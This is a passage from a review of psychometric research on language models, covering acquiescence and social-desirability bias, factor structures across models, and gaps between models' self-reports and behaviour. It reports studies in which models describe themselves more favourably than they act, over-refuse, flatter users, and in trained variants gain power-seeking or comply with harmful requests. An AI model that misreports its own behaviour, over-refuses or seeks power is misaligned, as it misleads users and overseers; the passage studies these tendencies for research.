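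All five sets gave five clear components, with average main loadings between 0.89 and 0.95. This gives limited support for a stable structure, because the test has only two items per trait, and they are near-opposites such as "is reserved" and "is outgoing, sociable". If each pair correlates at 0.9 after recoding and the pairs are unrelated, the eigenvalue formula gives five eigenvalues of 1.9 and five of 0.1. Any set of personas that differ on all five traits will then produce five components, provided the model's answers reflect what the words mean.

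The correlations between traits were less stable. With the plain set, extraversion correlated at −0.26 with conscientiousness, whereas the human studies that de Winter and colleagues cite give 0.21. Extraversion also correlated at 0.50 with psychopathy, compared with about zero in people. These correlations changed little with the realistic personas, but more with the Big Five set and the film characters. Among the film characters, the standard deviation of psychopathy scores was four times as large as in the plain set, presumably because films include villains. In a longer test, or one with items that fall between traits, such shifts in correlation could affect the factors themselves.

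Writing traits into the personas more deliberately creates other problems. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), language models wrote personas to match target scores on a short Eysenck questionnaire. When the models answered the same questionnaire in the role of these personas, they generally recovered the intended scores. But the descriptions closely mirrored some of the questionnaire's items, so the models were partly repeating what was already in the descriptions. Changing the target traits also greatly changed the demographics that the descriptions implied. A researcher who asks for more neurotic personas may also get personas of a different age or sex, and any item sensitive to age or sex will then correlate with neuroticism.

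### Whether persona effects carry over

Even with the same personas, a new model or a reworded prompt can change $B$. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured how much a model's preference between two answers shifts when one fact about a persona changes, such as its risk tolerance. They did this for 57 attributes in seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, before and after further training. The questions were about opinions, decisions and social judgements, and were not personality items.

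Persona effects in one model partly predicted those in another, typically accounting for 47% of their squared size when used directly as predictions. Further training strengthens some persona effects more than others, and the researchers described this with a separate multiplier for each attribute and type of question. They then applied one model's multipliers to another, adjusting only the overall strength. In 40 of 42 such transfers, these multipliers predicted the answers to new questions worse than a single multiplier shared by all attributes.

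When Zhou and colleagues reworded the prompt, newly fitted multipliers predicted better than the old ones in all six models tested, though changing only the examples in the prompt often did little harm. The similarities between the old and new multipliers were 0.97 to 0.99, but they fell to between 0.15 and 0.63 once the average multiplier was subtracted. A shared average can inflate Tucker's congruence coefficient in the same way.

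A fact's effect also varies from one description to another, although the formula assumes it is constant. In the models before further training, a statement about a trait had only 2% to 10% as much effect inside a full profile as it had alone. Some of this drop may come from the profile's length rather than its content. Either way, adding "is anxious" to a long biography may barely change the answers, so a researcher can't assume that personas will differ on a trait just because the prompt names it.

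Keeping the people fixed helps isolate the model's contribution. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), which continues Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's work on simulated employees, reports that the average correlation between items was 0.36 in a typical language model's answers and 0.25 in the answers of the same 100 people. A likely reason is that a real employee's answers depend on many things that aren't in an eleven-fact profile, such as a recent quarrel with a manager. These influences, which belong to $e$ in the formula, weaken the correlations between items. A model that has only the profile bases every answer on the same few facts.

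The model may also be wrong about which facts matter. In a separate comparison with US surveys, Zhou and colleagues found that models correctly identified the direction of a difference between human groups 57% to 70% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Two random halves of the human respondents agreed on the direction 95% of the time.

Persona effects can also fail to carry over from questionnaires to other text. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares a model's questionnaire answers with the probabilities it assigns to text it might write. Demographic personas moved the questionnaire answers in the directions expected from human data, but had no coherent effect on the probabilities. Answers to items for the same trait or value also became less consistent when the researchers made it less obvious what the items measured. A factor could therefore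 reappear with every prompt and persona set but describe only how the model fills in questionnaires.

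## How response bias and item wording produce a profile

A language model can fill in a questionnaire consistently even if its answers depend little on what the items mean, for example by agreeing with most of them. Sühr and colleagues tested three models for this with 50 Big Five marker items. For each respondent, they recoded the reverse-keyed items, then subtracted their average score from that of the forward-keyed items. Someone who answers according to content should score about the same on both. A program that always chose 5 would score 5 on the forward-keyed items and 1 on the recoded ones, a difference of 4.

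The average difference was close to 0 among the 1,015,342 people who had taken the test online. It was 0.6 for GPT-4, and about one person in nine had a larger difference. It was about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and almost nobody in the human sample agreed as indiscriminately as these two models.

### Trait, bias and noise in one answer

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff turned this idea into a measurement model for *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They write respondent $i$'s answer to item $j$, before any recoding, as

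$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5), and $\theta_i$ is the respondent's trait level. The sign $k_j$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed item. The response bias $b_i$ shifts every answer toward the same end of the scale, regardless of the item's content, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise.

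Take a respondent with a trait level of 3 and a bias of +1, and ignore the noise. On a forward-keyed item the answer is 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. On a reverse-keyed item it is also 4, which recoding turns into 2. A test with only forward-keyed items therefore gives this respondent a trait score of 4, and a test with only reverse-keyed items gives a score of 2. A test with equal numbers of both gives 3, the correct value. More generally, if a share $p$ of the items is reverse-keyed, the expected score is

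$$\theta + (1 - 2p)\,b$$

Sühr and colleagues' difference equals $2b$ in this notation, so GPT-4's 0.6 corresponds to a bias of 0.3 points.

### Telling trait from bias

Let $F$ be a respondent's average answer to the forward-keyed items and $R$ the average answer to the reverse-keyed items, again before recoding. With enough items the noise averages out, which leaves

$$F = \theta + b, \qquad R = 2m - \theta + b$$

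A higher trait level raises $F$ and lowers $R$, while a higher bias raises both. Across respondents, the covariance of the two averages is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(F, R) = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_\theta^2$ are the variances of bias and trait. The correlation between $F$ and $R$ is therefore negative when respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positive when they differ mainly in bias.

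If trait and bias are independent, $F$ and $R$ each have a variance of $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$. Dividing the covariance by this gives the correlation $\rho$, and rearranging gives the share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias:

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

A correlation $\rho$ of −1 means no bias, 0 means equal parts of trait and bias, and +1 means that respondents differ only in bias. Any remaining noise pulls $\rho$ toward 0, which makes two groups look more alike than they are.

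### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 46 open-weight and 10 proprietary models. Each model answered without a persona and saw every item in a fresh conversation. The human answers came from an existing dataset of 20,993 people. These are the correlations between the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed averages:

| Trait | People | All 56 models | 51 models whose answers varied |
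|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

By the formula, bias accounts for 9% to 16% of the differences between people and 81% to 90% of the differences between models. Five small or mid-sized open models each gave the same number for all 300 items. Without those five, bias still accounts for roughly 78% to 87% of the differences between models.

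This is compatible with Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's finding that forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items correlated negatively in every model they checked. Their rows were simulated employees, and in each analysis one model played all of them. If a model adds the same bias to every employee's answers, the averages shift but the correlations stay the same. The bias affects the correlations only when the rows come from models with different biases.

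Among the open models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger models were only slightly less biased. The correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25, and was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones. Their typical bias was about the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

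The human benchmark also depends on which people take the test. *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills* describes research on people aged 10 to 20. Some of them chose 4 and 5 far more often than 1 and 2 regardless of the item's content, while others did the opposite. A sample of teenagers would probably look somewhat more like the models.

### Why biased answers look consistent

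Response bias can also produce the high alphas that researchers often cite as evidence that a model has a personality. Suppose all of a test's items correlate at $r$ before recoding, purely because some respondents agree more than others. Recoding reverses the sign of each correlation between a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed item. In a long test, the average correlation after recoding is then about

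$$r\,(1 - 2p)^2$$

With $r$ = 0.61, the average correlation is 0.61 if every item is forward-keyed, 0.22 if a fifth of the items are reverse-keyed, and about 0 if half are. If a trait rather than response bias caused the correlations, the share of reverse-keyed items would not affect the average.

To test this, Meyer and colleagues added 24 measures of risk-taking to the five Big Five scales. Some were questionnaires and others were tasks such as choosing between two lotteries, where a model might be biased toward whichever option is labeled "B". Measures with a larger share of reverse-keyed items tended to have a lower average correlation between items in the models' answers (a correlation of −0.95 across the 29 measures). Measures with few or no reverse-keyed items had an average inter-item correlation of 0.61, the value used in the example, and alphas from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced measures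 the average correlation was about zero, and one task had an alpha of −0.52.

In people, the corresponding correlation was −0.41. Their answers were less consistent than the models' on forward-keyed measures but more consistent on balanced ones, as one would expect if people's answers depend more on the trait and less on response bias.

The pattern was about as strong under other prompts. The researchers used ten conditions. These varied whether the model could see earlier items, whether it wrote its answer or the researchers took the answer from its next-word probabilities, and whether the options appeared in reverse order. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. Splitting the models at 7.5 billion parameters changed it by at most 0.09 in any condition.

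### Making a profile by choosing items

The formula $\theta + (1-2p)b$ also shows how to give a model almost any profile. The respondent in the earlier example has a bias of +1 and a level of 3 on all five traits. If a researcher tested it with forward-keyed items for extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness, and reverse-keyed items for neuroticism, it would score 4 on the first four traits and 2 on neuroticism. This is the profile of someone outgoing, kind, reliable, curious and calm. If the researcher swapped the keying for every trait, the same respondent would score 2 on the first four traits and 4 on neuroticism.

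The choice of items can also reverse a comparison between models. On forward-keyed extraversion items, the first model scores 4 and a second model with the same traits but a bias of −1 scores 2. On reverse-keyed items, the first scores 2 and the second scores 4. This can happen unintentionally, because many published tests contain few reverse-keyed items, and an author who shortens a test by keeping the most consistent items may remove some of them.

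Meyer and colleagues checked how much real profiles move by scoring the two kinds of item separately on 14 of the measures. They ranked respondents by average absolute bias, which was 0.09 for the human average and ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 across the models. The proprietary models averaged 0.23 and the open ones 0.48. A randomly chosen person would usually have a larger bias than 0.09, because the human figure is based on an average over thousands of people, in which the biases of those who tend to agree and those who tend to disagree largely cancel. This comparison is therefore less informative than the bias shares, which come from the differences between individuals.

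### Agreement is only one kind of bias

Some models were biased toward the top of the scale and others toward the bottom. Training that makes models agreeable toward users can't be the whole explanation, because it should push them all toward agreement.

Studies of yes/no questions also disagree about the direction of the bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models questions about legal texts, such as whether a clause is valid. In English, the models answered "no" more often than they chose the equivalent option in a neutral question. In most cases this also happened when the question asked whether they disagreed, so Braun concluded that the models favour the word "no" whether it expresses disagreement or agreement.

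The balanced comparison instead suggests that most of the models favoured "yes". A consistent model that says "no" to "Do you agree?" should say "yes" to "Do you disagree?", so half of its answers to the two questions together should be "no". In Braun's data, four of the models said "no" only 35% to 40% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 51% of the time. The two comparisons may differ because the neutral question had its own bias toward the option listed first. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), which compares opposite wordings, found a preference for "no" with plain questions in every combination of model and language, though its size varied a lot. So the direction of a model's bias on one set of questions doesn't reliably predict its direction on another.

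The positive correlations could also arise because models misread reverse-keyed items. Suppose a model with a conscientiousness of 4 answers "can be somewhat careless" as though it meant "is careful". It gives a 4 to both kinds of item, so the formulas give a trait level of 3 and a bias of +1. If its conscientiousness were 2, the same mistake would look like a bias of −1. Misreading can therefore make real differences in a trait look like bias in both directions.

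*Probable but Not Valid* favours misreading as the explanation for its simulated employees' answers. The typical language model agreed only 0.21 human standard deviations more than people did, and the pattern fitted mistakes on reversed and negated items better than a general tendency to agree. In Meyer and colleagues' data, misreading is probably a smaller part of the explanation. When they left out reverse-keyed items that contain a negation, no correlation changed by more than 0.08. They also found that each model's bias was fairly stable in direction and size within a questionnaire, whereas a model that misread the reversed items but was otherwise agreeable and calm would seem to have a positive bias on agreeableness and a negative one on neuroticism.

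### Socially desirable answers

Models also tend to describe themselves favorably, which is a different bias from agreeing too much. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item Big Five test and varied how many items appeared in each prompt. GPT-4's neuroticism score fell from 2.87 with one item per prompt to 2.02 with twenty, and its scores on the other four traits rose by 0.73 to 0.96 points. The average change was 1.20 human standard deviations.

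This is probably because a batch of items makes it obvious that the prompt is a personality test. Given five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey had about the same effect on its scores as asking five items at once.

Reverse-keyed items don't expose this bias. Suppose a respondent has an agreeableness of 3 but wants to appear one point kinder. It answers 4 to "is helpful and unselfish with others" and 2 to "tends to find fault with others", which becomes 4 after recoding. Forward-keyed, reverse-keyed and balanced tests all give a score of 4. In the measurement model, wanting to look good changes $\theta$ rather than $b$, so Meyer and colleagues count it as trait variance.

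When Salecha and colleagues reworded every item to be reverse-keyed, GPT-4's average shift in the desirable direction fell from about 0.8 points to 0.37. If the larger batches had only made GPT-4 more inclined to agree, its scores on extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness would have fallen on the reworded test. The shift remained positive, so agreement may explain part of the shift but not all of it.

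Desirable answers may sometimes be accurate. Developers train assistants to be helpful and polite, and Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) found in *Personality Without Persons?* that instruction-tuned models had more desirable Big Five scores than their base versions. Some of this difference may reflect a real change in how the models behave. But GPT-4's neuroticism score changed by 0.85 points with the number of items in the prompt, without any change to the model.

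### Balancing the items and matching the options

Psychologists reduce agreement bias in people by balancing the items. The BFI-2 has equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items for every trait and facet, so the bias cancels out of the scores. It remains in the answers to individual items, which affects factor analysis. In *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2*, Yoshino, Shimotsukasa and colleagues (2022) therefore averaged each person's 60 answers before recoding and subtracted this average from every answer. In a balanced test the average is $m + b$, so the subtraction leaves only $k_j(\theta - m)$ and noise. In an unbalanced test the average also contains some of the trait, so the subtraction removes part of the trait too.

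Balancing has limits even against agreement bias. A model that answers 5 to everything scores 3 on a balanced test, the same as a respondent who really is in the middle. Researchers should therefore report the bias, $(F + R)/2 - m$, next to each trait score. The measurement model also doesn't account for the top and bottom of the scale. A respondent with a trait level of 5 and a bias of +1 can't answer 6 to a forward-keyed item, so it scores 5 on the forward-keyed items, 4 on the recoded ones and 4.5 overall.

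Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale on half of the items, which would take less work than rewording them. Nobody has tested this yet, and reversing the scale on all the items at once did not help.

Socially desirable answering needs a different remedy. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) arranged 60 statements in 30 pairs. The two statements in a pair concern different traits, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated them about equally desirable. The respondent says which one fits better and by how much, so it can't endorse everything that sounds good.

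Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered as 50 personas with known Big Five profiles, once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. The second instruction produced a statistically significant shift toward desirable scores in all 45 combinations of model and trait with ordinary ratings, but in only 4 with the matched pairs.

The pairs recovered the personas' intended profiles less accurately, although most correlations with those profiles were above 0.50. Part of the loss may come from having 30 answers instead of 60. The experiment measured faking on request, so it gives only indirect evidence about a model that gives overly favorable answers about itself without being told to.

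### What a large bias share leaves open

The 81% to 90% figure is a share of the differences between models, and those differences may be small. Suppose 56 models all had an agreeableness of exactly 4.5 and differed slightly in bias. Bias would account for all of the variation between them, even though all of them were strongly and reliably agreeable. The figure therefore can't show that models have no dispositions, and Meyer and colleagues warn against that conclusion.

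In their data, most models scored near the midpoint on every trait, which counts against a strong shared disposition. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because any model that gives similar answers to every item gets a trait estimate of about 3. The researchers also presented one item at a time, and in Salecha and colleagues' study, GPT-4 scored much closer to the middle in that format.

The bias share also does not apply to differences between the personas that one model can play, because the study includes each model only once, in its default state. The study used temperature zero for all the answers, so a model that gives "3" a probability of 51% and "4" a probability of 49% looks the same as one that is certain of "3". Meyer and colleagues think that sampling the answers would change little, given how large the effect is, but they did not test this.

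The evidence is weakest for the proprietary models, which are the ones most people use. The researchers tested only ten of them and did not run them under the other prompt conditions. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the bias share for this group could be well below that for the open models.

Models differ in ways that a constant bias can't explain. In Kriegmair and Wulff's *Machine individuality* (2026), ten open models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how positive, how concrete, or how masculine or feminine each word is. The analysis separated what all the models agreed on, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, its particular reactions to particular words, and noise. The particular reactions accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, from 4.8% for how positive a word is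 to 34.0% for its association with gender. A model's unusual ratings on 13 scales also predicted its unusual ratings on the 14th better than other models' ratings did. Kriegmair and Wulff call this individuality, but a reaction to a word is not in itself a personality trait, and they leave open whether these reactions predict anything else a model does.

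## Factors that appear when models are compared with each other

Kriegmair and Wulff's word ratings suggest that models differ in stable ways that the Big Five may not describe. Researchers can look for such differences by collecting data from many models and keeping whatever factors appear. Three studies from 2026 did this. One found a single dominant dimension, another found five factors, and the third found three.

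Results like these depend on the item pool, as they do with people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten standard ability benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. Models that do well on one of these benchmarks usually do well on the others. But the benchmarks didn't measure warmth or caution, so the result doesn't show whether models differ in those respects.

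### One dimension across 45 human questionnaires

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) used the widest of the three pools in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires designed for people, on subjects including personality, empathy, anxiety, religion and political attitudes. Each request contained one item and its answer scale. The main prompt, which was neutral, told the model that it was completing a psychometric questionnaire but not who to be.

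The researchers first ran a factor analysis for each questionnaire, or a principal component analysis if too few models had answered every item. They used the loadings on the first factor to give each model one score per questionnaire. Then they ran a principal component analysis on the resulting 45 scores for each of the 50 models. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance, the second for 12.0% and the third for 6.8%. With 45 unrelated scores, the largest component would account for only about 8%, so the first component is clearly not due to chance, and the second probably isn't either.

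The 47.1% is a share of the variance in questionnaire scores. The share for single answers could be far smaller, because averaging answers into a score removes most of what is specific to each item. For example, if each of 45 questionnaires had 30 items and every pair of items correlated at 0.10, the largest component would account for 10% of the variance in the 1,350 items but 77% of the variance in the 45 questionnaire averages.

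The Big Five also couldn't appear as separate factors, because the final analysis used one score per questionnaire and so reduced the five traits of the BFI-2 to a single number. The first component of the BFI-2 explained only 30.4% of the variance in its items, and parallel analysis indicated 11 dimensions. Plisiecki and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up this detail for simplicity.

#### What the dimension measures

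The researchers call the component the Pinocchio dimension, because models with high scores more readily agree with statements about feelings and bodily sensations, such as "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming". Scores ranged from −10.34 for GPT-5.4 Pro to 8.05 for Cohere's small Command R7B. Models from the same developer could have very different scores, such as 5.52 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and −7.54 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

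To test this interpretation, the researchers repeated the questionnaires with a human-simulation prompt, which told the model to answer as a typical human would and not as an AI. On a typical item, the variance between models was about 61% lower than with the neutral prompt. Models apparently give much more similar answers for a typical human than for themselves. The items with the largest drops in variance included ones about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy, but also "Is persistent, works until the task is finished".

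The researchers then computed a second score for each model from its neutral answers, giving more weight to items on which human simulation reduced disagreement more. This score correlated at 0.86 with the Pinocchio dimension. The correlation is weaker support than its size suggests, because both scores come from the same neutral answers. Human simulation reduced disagreement on the typical item, so the second score probably includes most of the item pool. Its formula also doesn't reverse any items, so response bias could produce some of the correlation.

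As a more independent test, three psychology students rated 300 items on six properties without seeing any model's answers. Items about inner life tended to correlate more positively with the dimension, and items that make a person look good more negatively. In a regression with all six properties, the standardised coefficients were 0.23 for inner life and −0.41 for social desirability. Claiming inner experience is therefore only part of what separates the models, and giving undesirable answers seems to be a larger part. The six ratings accounted for 22.1% of the variation between items.

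The scoring of one questionnaire may have weakened these results. Seven of the ten items with the most negative correlations come from the BIS/BAS scales, including "Criticism or scolding hurts me quite a bit." In the published version, 1 means "very true for me" and 4 means "very false for me", the reverse of most questionnaires. If the researchers kept that order, a negative correlation means models that score high on the dimension agree with these items. Reversing the scores for these items might strengthen the link with inner life.

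A third prompt asked models to answer as themselves, using whatever in their own processing most resembled the human experience in question. Disagreement between models rose by about 20%, and the largest component accounted for 41.3% of the variance, so a dominant dimension also appears without the neutral wording. The order of the models was less stable, with a rank correlation of 0.48 between scores from this prompt and the neutral one, computed with the same item weights.

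The researchers don't report the largest component's share when models simulate people. That figure would help show whether the dimension disappears when models stop answering for themselves. They also didn't analyse people's answers to the same 45 questionnaires. Like models, people differ in how favourably they describe themselves, so a large general component might appear in human data too.

### Items written for models

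A model can't have friends at work or care how it dresses, so many of these items make little sense for it. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things assistants do, such as refusing harmless requests, flattering users or adding disclaimers. The items covered 12 topics, with 20 direct statements and 5 scenarios for each. The direct statements used the usual scale from 1 to 5. Each scenario described a user's request and offered four possible responses.

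Contreras wrote statements that describe observable tendencies ("I tend to") instead of inner states ("I feel"), and avoided words such as "always", which produce uniform answers. Contreras also avoided statements that make the model admit a fault. Models would all reject a statement that they refuse requests unnecessarily, so one item instead reads "I would rather over-refuse than under-refuse."

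Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Contreras analysed the 240 direct statements using the first 15 runs, with an oblique rotation, and kept 100 items that loaded clearly on one factor. These are the five factors:

| Factor | High scorers describe themselves as | Items kept | Variance explained | Congruence between halves of the runs |
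|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adaptive, structured and engaged | 29 | 8.0% | 0.976 |
| Deference | staying within the request and withholding judgement | 26 | 7.8% | 0.973 |
| Guardedness | cautious and quick to refuse ambiguous requests | 16 | 5.5% | 0.968 |
| Boldness | original, confident and opinionated | 10 | 5.0% | 0.957 |
| Verbosity | adding disclaimers, background and offers of help | 19 | 4.9% | 0.961 |

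#### Why five

Parallel analysis indicated 19 factors. Contreras judged that most of these were small artifacts of the method, with three or fewer high-loading items each, and instead compared solutions with five to nine factors. The five-factor solution kept the most items, replicated best and was the easiest to interpret. These were reasonable grounds for choosing among those solutions, but the comparison left out solutions with fewer than five factors.

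The repeated runs may explain why parallel analysis suggested so many factors. The table had 375 rows, but they came from only 25 models, and runs of the same model are very similar. If the table held 375 independent rows of random answers, the largest eigenvalue would be about 3. But if each of the 25 models had an arbitrary answer to every item and repeated it in all 15 runs, there would be 24 nonzero eigenvalues with an average of 10. Parallel analysis that uses 375 independent random rows for comparison could therefore keep almost all 24 as factors, even if the items had no common structure.

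With so few models, large factors can also arise by chance. If 25 models differed at random on 240 items, the five largest components of their average answers would account for about 30% of the variance. Contreras's five factors account for 31.2%. Noise between runs and the factor model's exclusion of variance specific to each item both lower Contreras's percentage, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But without a suitable baseline, the 31.2% isn't evidence of structure.

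The content of the factors is better evidence. Six of the 16 guardedness items come from the 20 items Contreras wrote about refusals, and all six load in the same direction. They would be unlikely to group this way if the answers were random.

#### How robust the five factors are

The congruence of at least 0.957 comes from comparing runs 1–15 with runs 16–30 of the same models. The factors also barely changed when Contreras replaced each model's 15 runs with their average. In a harder test, Contreras repeated the analysis without the models from one developer at a time. After aligning the axes, every factor had a congruence of at least 0.90 in 13 of the 17 repetitions. Removing OpenAI's four models lowered the congruence for verbosity to 0.61, and removing a single model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, lowered the congruence for boldness to 0.87.

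In a confirmatory test on the second half of the runs, the CFI was 0.53 when each item could load on only one factor and 0.65 when items could load on several, both far below the usual standard of 0.95. The corresponding RMSEA values were 0.08 and 0.07, which are acceptable by older standards. The five factors therefore recur reliably in these models' answers but leave many of the correlations between items unexplained.

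These factors may partly reflect response bias. About half of the original statements were reverse-keyed, but every item that Contreras kept for responsiveness or deference raises the score when a model disagrees with it, even when the items point in opposite directions. For example, a model scores higher on responsiveness if it rejects "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification", and also if it rejects a statement that it follows instructions exactly. For guardedness and boldness, agreeing with any item raises the score, so a tendency to agree would raise those scores and lower responsiveness and deference. Consistent with this, responsiveness correlated at −0.63 with boldness, and deference at −0.64 with guardedness, although responsiveness and guardedness were nearly unrelated.

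Contreras also compared the factors with Big Five scores from the BFI. No correlation was significant after correction for multiple tests, so Contreras concluded that the factors measure something different. But with 25 models and 25 correlations, a correlation had to reach about 0.59 to be significant, and the largest was 0.53. The comparison rules out a near-perfect match between a new factor and a Big Five trait, but not a substantial overlap.

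### Whether self-reports match behaviour

Contreras's study mainly tested whether models' descriptions of themselves match their behaviour. Earlier studies had found a gap between the two, but they used human questionnaires, so the gap could have come from measuring models on human traits. If items about assistant behaviour also fail to predict that behaviour, the human traits can't be the whole explanation.

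For each of the 12 topics, Contreras ranked the models by their direct statements and again by their choices in the questionnaire's scenarios. The average correlation between the two rankings was −0.067. A model that described itself as cautious was no more likely than others to choose the cautious option in a concrete situation. The questionnaire results alone therefore show that at least one of the two formats must be a poor measure of what models would do.

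To measure behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to 20 ordinary requests. One user asked for the difference between a crocodile and an alligator, which a model can explain briefly or at length. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the five factors. Three language models rated all 2,500, except that none rated replies from its own developer's models.

| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges |
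|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Noise in the human ratings can't fully explain the average correlation of 0.09. The reliability of two measures limits how highly they can correlate, and Contreras estimated that limit at between 0.55 and 0.78 here, depending on the factor. Guardedness is the clearest example. People's ratings of it were the most reliable of the five and agreed best with the model judges' ratings, yet self-reports didn't predict them. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it nearly two standard deviations above average.

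Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is about 71% of the highest value one could expect, but the confidence interval includes zero. Self-reported verbosity also correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote.

Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only at 0.18 with human ratings. A researcher who used only model judges would have concluded that these self-reports worked fairly well, so validating one automated measure with another may mislead. The difference between the two correlations was statistically significant, but only without correction for testing five factors. The correlation with the judges' ratings remained after controlling for the length and formatting of replies. One possible explanation is that judges and respondents have learned similar ideas of what a helpful assistant sounds like.

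The study has only 25 models and four requests per factor, so the correlations for single factors are imprecise. For guardedness, for example, the confidence interval runs from −0.49 to 0.16. Self-reports might also match behaviour more closely if the requests put more pressure on a model to refuse. Still, the average correlation is low, so these self-reports are hard to defend as a general guide to behaviour.

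### Three factors among variants of the same model

Researchers can avoid the problem with self-reports by scoring behaviour from the start. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested 24 traits this way, including agreeableness, narcissism, power-seeking and claiming to be sentient. They wrote at least 100 test questions for each trait, and a language model scored the replies from 0 to 100.

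The researchers worked with Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and the larger Nemotron 3 Super. Three models are far too few for a factor analysis, so they created variants of each by trying to raise one trait at a time. They used four methods: system prompts, eight examples in the prompt, further training on 50 sample answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait. For seven traits they also trained variants in the opposite direction. They then scored every variant on all the traits.

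A typical variant changed mainly on its target trait, and its other traits moved by about a quarter as much on average. These smaller changes are enough to produce clear correlations. Suppose that one variant rises by 1 on narcissism and 0.27 on power-seeking, another rises by 0.27 on narcissism and 1 on power-seeking, and many others change on neither. The correlation between the two traits is then close to 2 × 0.27/(1 + 0.27²) = 0.50. Factors in such data describe which traits move together when someone tries to change one of them.

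For the factor analysis, Hunter and colleagues used 19 of the 24 traits, leaving out five that cover topics such as reasoning style and taste. They analysed each model separately, with 73 to 89 variants per model, and used varimax rotation. Before the analysis, they subtracted the average change for each method, because even training on examples chosen to elicit nothing in particular shifted the traits. Without the subtraction, some of the correlations could have reflected the method instead of the target. Parallel analysis indicated three factors for both versions of Qwen and four for Nemotron, but they used three for every model. Together, the three factors account for about half of the variance.

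| Factor | Traits with the strongest loadings |
|---|---|
| 1 | Narcissism 0.86, claiming superintelligence 0.85, risk-taking 0.83, power-seeking 0.81, sycophancy 0.73 |
| 2 | Agreeableness 0.88, caring about the user 0.83, punitiveness −0.68 |
| 3 | Honesty-humility 0.92, cooperation 0.78, rule-based ethics 0.75 |

Each model's factors had a congruence of at least 0.92 with the average of the other two models' factors. When the researchers shuffled the scores for each trait, 95% of the congruence values were below 0.58. This is a stronger result than agreement between runs of one model, since Nemotron comes from a different developer. But all three models had the same target traits, sample answers and judge. Hunter and colleagues point out that the sample answers never express only one trait. If the answers meant to show narcissism also sounded reckless, all three models could have learned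 both traits from the same text.

The mix of training methods also affects the results. The side effects of training on sample answers correlated at only 0.42 with those of reinforcement learning. In an analysis of only the variants trained on sample answers to raise a trait, parallel analysis supported just one or two factors, but with 14 to 18 rows per model, a real third factor would be hard to tell from chance.

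#### How human the pattern is

People high in honesty-humility tend to be low in narcissism, and people high in neuroticism tend to dislike risk. One test of whether models' traits were connected in similar ways used Claude Opus 5.5 to turn known human correlations into predictions of how training on one trait would change each of the others. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the changes measured after training on sample answers, and 0.41 for the pairs of traits with the strongest human correlations.

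There is some resemblance, but it may not be specific to human personality. Claude did about equally well (0.34 to 0.35) when the researchers gave it no theory, and results from the other two models predicted the changes much better (0.71).

Some of the errors were large. Training a model to be cooperative lowered its agreeableness and its care for the user, and made it more willing to comply with harmful requests. Correlations found in humans predict the opposite of all three changes.

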